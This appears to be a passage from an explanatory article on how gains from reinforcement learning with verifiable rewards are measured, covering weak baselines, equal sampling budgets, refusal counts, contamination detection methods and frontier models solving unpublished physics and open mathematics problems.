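In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the study that trained on one problem. They compared the models' scores before training, as given in the papers, with scores from the models' developers and a standardized evaluation. In most of the papers, the starting score was so low that it was unclear how much the model had really improved. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model does when properly tested. The low starting scores likely came from ordinary testing problems, such as a grading program that misses correct answers, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a tight limit on length or a prompt without worked examples.

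*Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while the standardized evaluation gave 64.3%. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% by leaving out the chat template. The table shows how the reported gains, in percentage points, would change if the published trained scores were compared with different baselines.

| Reward | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
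|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

Researchers at Graphcore, a chip company, made a similar subtraction in their summary of Shao and colleagues' paper and estimated that about 15 points remained for the correct reward and 5 for the random one.

This subtraction may understate the gain, because a better setup could also raise the trained model's score. If it raised both scores by 15 points, the gain would stay the same. Measuring the gain requires testing both models with the better setup, which outsiders can do only if they have the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore asked researchers to release their weights and the models' individual answers.

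*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the original results hold under several prompts. It also reports that a prompt of meaningless filler text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt and beat every established prompt the team tried. If filler text can raise the score that much, a single prompt can't provide a fair baseline for this model. In the February 2026 revision of the original paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in capability.

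A fairer method is to try the same prompts on both models with a separate set of practice problems, pick the best prompt for each, and then run the test. Another is to give both models the same brief training before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) first trains a model on one labelled example, so that it learns the format, and then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding answers that match the model's majority answer. On a test of clinical decisions, ordinary evaluation had substantially underestimated the base models. This method is less suitable for auditing memorization, though, because practice on the test questions could also bring out memorized answers.

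### Equal numbers of attempts

A model that solves a problem 40% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Comparing a trained model's best of eight with a base model's single attempt could therefore show a gain from 40% to 98% even if training had no effect.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested seven published models with the same verifier and family of prompts. For each problem, they averaged the results of 32 attempts. Here are six of their 14 comparisons.

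| Trained model | Test | Published score, % | Score when retested, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

The published score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, so the errors did not all inflate the scores. On AIME, Tu and colleagues found that the random seed and sampling settings alone can change a score by 3 to 5 points. The comparison shows that published scores are hard to compare, but it covers only finished models, so it does not show how much of each model's gain over its base would remain.

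Plotting success against the number of attempts gives more information than any single score. If the base model catches up after many attempts, as it often does, training mainly made the model more reliable. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were near the limit of what the model could do. The starting checkpoint also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to early pretraining checkpoints and raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning after SFT mainly raised the probability of answers the model could already give.

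A model can also gain points by refusing less often. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 63 for a version trained with RLVR. Counting unanswered questions as wrong would make the trained model look better, but on the questions both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% before training and 17.1% after. A version trained by SFT answered nearly as many questions, so RLVR isn't the only cause of this effect. Fewer refusals don't always explain the whole gain. DeepSeek-R1 left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but it was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%).

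### A minimum standard for reporting

From these results, Tu and colleagues derive three requirements for any paper that claims a gain from RLVR:

1. Test both models with the same number of attempts and the same settings. Show success as a function of the number of attempts, and repeat the measurement with at least three random seeds.
2. Report how many questions each model left unanswered, the accuracy on those that both attempted, and how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. If a language model marks the answers, show how much the scores change when its instructions change.
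3. Check each benchmark for contamination by searching the training data where possible and by giving the model partial problems. Include at least one test set that the model can't complete from fragments, and treat contaminated sets as tests of memory.

The confidence measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. A group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy contributes a gap of 20 percentage points.

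Tu and colleagues claim that gains in reasoning remain provisional without these controls, not that RLVR is ineffective. Applying their standard would have revealed most of the measurement problems described so far. But the standard doesn't require tests on altered problems or a related task, so a paper could meet it with a model that has learned a narrow heuristic.

### New problems and related tasks

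A problem is new to a model only if someone wrote it after developers had collected the data for every stage of training. Checking the pretraining cutoff isn't enough, because developers may collect problems for SFT and RLVR much later. Even a new contest can contain a variant of an old problem, so the auditor should also search for close matches.

Held-out problems from an existing benchmark are a weak test of how widely a skill applies. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some models on benchmarks' training problems and others on the test problems. Both groups did almost equally well on the test. This is also some evidence against storage, because training on the test problems should have given a large advantage if RLVR had mainly stored answers. However, the trained models struggled when the type of problem, the level of difficulty or the assumptions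 in the question changed, and the original benchmarks had not revealed these weaknesses.

Altered problems, like those in the tests with new numbers and changed methods, narrow the explanation further. The related task should then require the same skill in a different setting. For example, a model trained to write programs for one kind of simulation could be tested on another kind that uses the same laws of motion. The auditor has to check again that the baseline is fair, because formatting carries over too. When Lyu accepted answers in any form, 82% of the gain outside mathematics disappeared. That figure combines 46 comparisons, so the problem wasn't limited to one unusual test.

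Failure on a related task doesn't mean that the model memorized its answers. A perfect algorithm for addition won't help with geometry.

### An invented case

Suppose a paper reports that RLVR raised a model's score on 500 public competition problems from 36% to 70%. With a proper prompt, the model scores 52% before RLVR and still scores 70% after it. On 200 problems written after the training data cutoff for both versions, the model scores 40% before RLVR and 51% after it.

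| Measurement | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 36% | 70% | 34 |
| With a proper prompt | 52% | 70% | 18 |
| On new problems | 40% | 51% | 11 |

The proper prompt accounts for 16 points, nearly half of the claimed gain. The gain is another 7 points smaller on the new problems, which isn't enough to show that memorized answers raised it on the old ones. With one answer per problem, and treating the two models' results as independent, the standard error is about 3 points for the gain on the old problems and 5 for the gain on the new ones. The difference between the gains has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could produce a difference of 7. The new problems also seem to be harder, which could shrink the gain without any memorization.

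The 11-point gain is uncertain too, with a 95% range from about 1 to 21 points. Comparing the models problem by problem would make the estimate more precise.

Suppose the auditor finds that both models solve about 80% of the new problems within 64 attempts, and that the gain survives on altered versions but disappears on a related task. The auditor could fairly conclude that training made the model roughly 11 points more reliable on this kind of competition problem. These findings would justify neither the published 34-point gain nor dismissing the model as a lookup table.

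### Detecting test problems in the training data

An outsider may also want to know whether the developers used the test problems in RLVR. If they published their training data, searching it is better than any statistical test. Many developers release only the finished model, so researchers have looked in its answers for signs that it was trained on the test problems.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, proposed such a method in February 2026. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B for about six epochs and found that its answers to practised problems became more alike than its answers to unseen ones. For 45% of the practised problems, the answers fell into at most two patterns of reasoning, compared with 22% of the unseen ones. Their test works as follows:

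1. Sample 32 answers to the problem.
2. For each pair of answers, count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. Turning "x = 27" into "x = 28" takes one replacement in six characters, so the distance is 0.17.
3. For each answer, keep only the distance to the answer most like it.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the model practised the problem.

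Across eight models, the test ranked a practised problem above an unseen one 70% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the best older method and 50% for guessing. Rewording the problems made almost no difference in the one model where this was tried.

For four of the models, the unseen problems came from different sources than the practised ones, including AIME and other difficult collections. A model may give more varied answers to harder problems whether or not it has practised them. The other four models trained on computer-generated puzzles, and their unseen problems were also generated puzzles. The average for these models was still 68%, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

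A success rate of 70% is too low to judge individual problems. If the distances for seen and unseen problems follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of unseen problems, the test would catch about 18% of the seen ones. If 100 of 1,000 problems had been used in training, it would flag about 18 of those and 45 of the other 900, so most of the flagged problems would be false positives. The test is more useful for a whole benchmark, where weak evidence from many problems adds up, but only if the auditor has similar problems known to be unseen by the model.

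Tests based on likelihood, which measure the probability the model assigns to a text, do even worse after RLVR. In *From Representation to Readout* (October 2026), Dai, Hu and colleagues mixed 64 MATH-500 problems into a set of 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B and kept another 64 out. After two epochs of SFT, a likelihood test ranked a practised problem above an unseen one 91% of the time. After a comparable amount of GRPO, the figure was 49%, the same as before training.

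The proposed explanation is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so training doesn't favour the wording of the reference solution. That solution became less probable during GRPO, by about the same amount for practised and unseen problems.

The model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the practised problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones. The final gap of 8.2 points is uncertain because there were so few problems, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 15.9 points. More of the gap came from the decline on unseen problems than from the improvement on practised ones, so it doesn't directly measure stored answers. Still, comparing accuracy on practised problems and closely matched new ones may reveal an effect that likelihood tests miss.

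Large training runs make detection harder. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) trained a 7B Olmo 3 model on more than 2.5 million examples, including 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. It then tested twelve detection methods on practised and unseen problems from the same sources. The best method averaged 52.9% across all tasks and training stages. After reinforcement learning, the February method scored 57.1% on mathematics and slightly below 50% on programming, instruction following and general questions.

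*WildTrace* also shows that comparing mismatched problems can be very misleading. A likelihood test separated general questions from programming questions 90.8% of the time even though the model had trained on neither, so the test was detecting the subject rather than the training data.

Detection gets much weaker with scale in SFT, where one common method's average fell from 80% with 10,000 training examples to 50% with 100,000. Large runs usually repeat each example only a few times, which leaves a weaker trace. Detection therefore probably works best on small, heavily repeated problem sets, where RLVR is also most likely to store answers. An outsider can conclude almost nothing from a negative result on a large run with little repetition.

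### Frontier models on unpublished and open problems

Problems with no published solution avoid much of this uncertainty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The answers are hard-to-guess numbers. The AI agents could write and run programs, and each attempted the set once with web search and once without.

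| Agent's model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the problems are altered versions of published work. One changes a calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four-dimensional spacetime. The published formulas no longer apply unchanged, and the new equations have to be solved numerically. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas anyway and got the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra solved it.

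Stored answers can't explain 49 correct results on problems like these. Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out leaks, because some of the physicists used AI tools while preparing their solutions. But several of GPT-6 Astra's answers that Chandra's team first marked wrong turned out to be right when the physicists found errors in their own solutions. The model can't have copied those answers from a leak, since the physicists' original solutions were wrong.

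Memory still plays a large part. The agents did about as well without web search, even though many problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of that literature. But the models also combine those formulas with new calculations.

Open problems in mathematics and computer science provide even clearer evidence. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. One was that the running time of 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, could not have an exponent below 2. The proof lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams (October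 2026), an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

The model can't have recalled the proof, because none existed, and the literature it was trained on treated the opposite conclusion as a standard assumption. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as another problem that AI agents have solved.

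None of these results shows what RLVR contributed, because the models also went through pretraining and other kinds of training, and the physics agents had tools. To measure RLVR's contribution, a laboratory would have to test the model from just before RLVR on the same problems with the same tools. Results from small academic runs can't replace that comparison. Lambert, who worked on *Spurious Rewards*, accepts in a 2025 Interconnects newsletter post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that much of the small-scale open research is partly about formatting. He expects reinforcement learning with far more computing power to teach new behaviour, but says that academic experiments have not reached that scale.

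Success on new problems also doesn't validate a model's scores on old ones, whose answers it may still recall. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how often a model succeeds. The open-problem results are limited evidence of that, because a single proof shows only that the model succeeded at least once.
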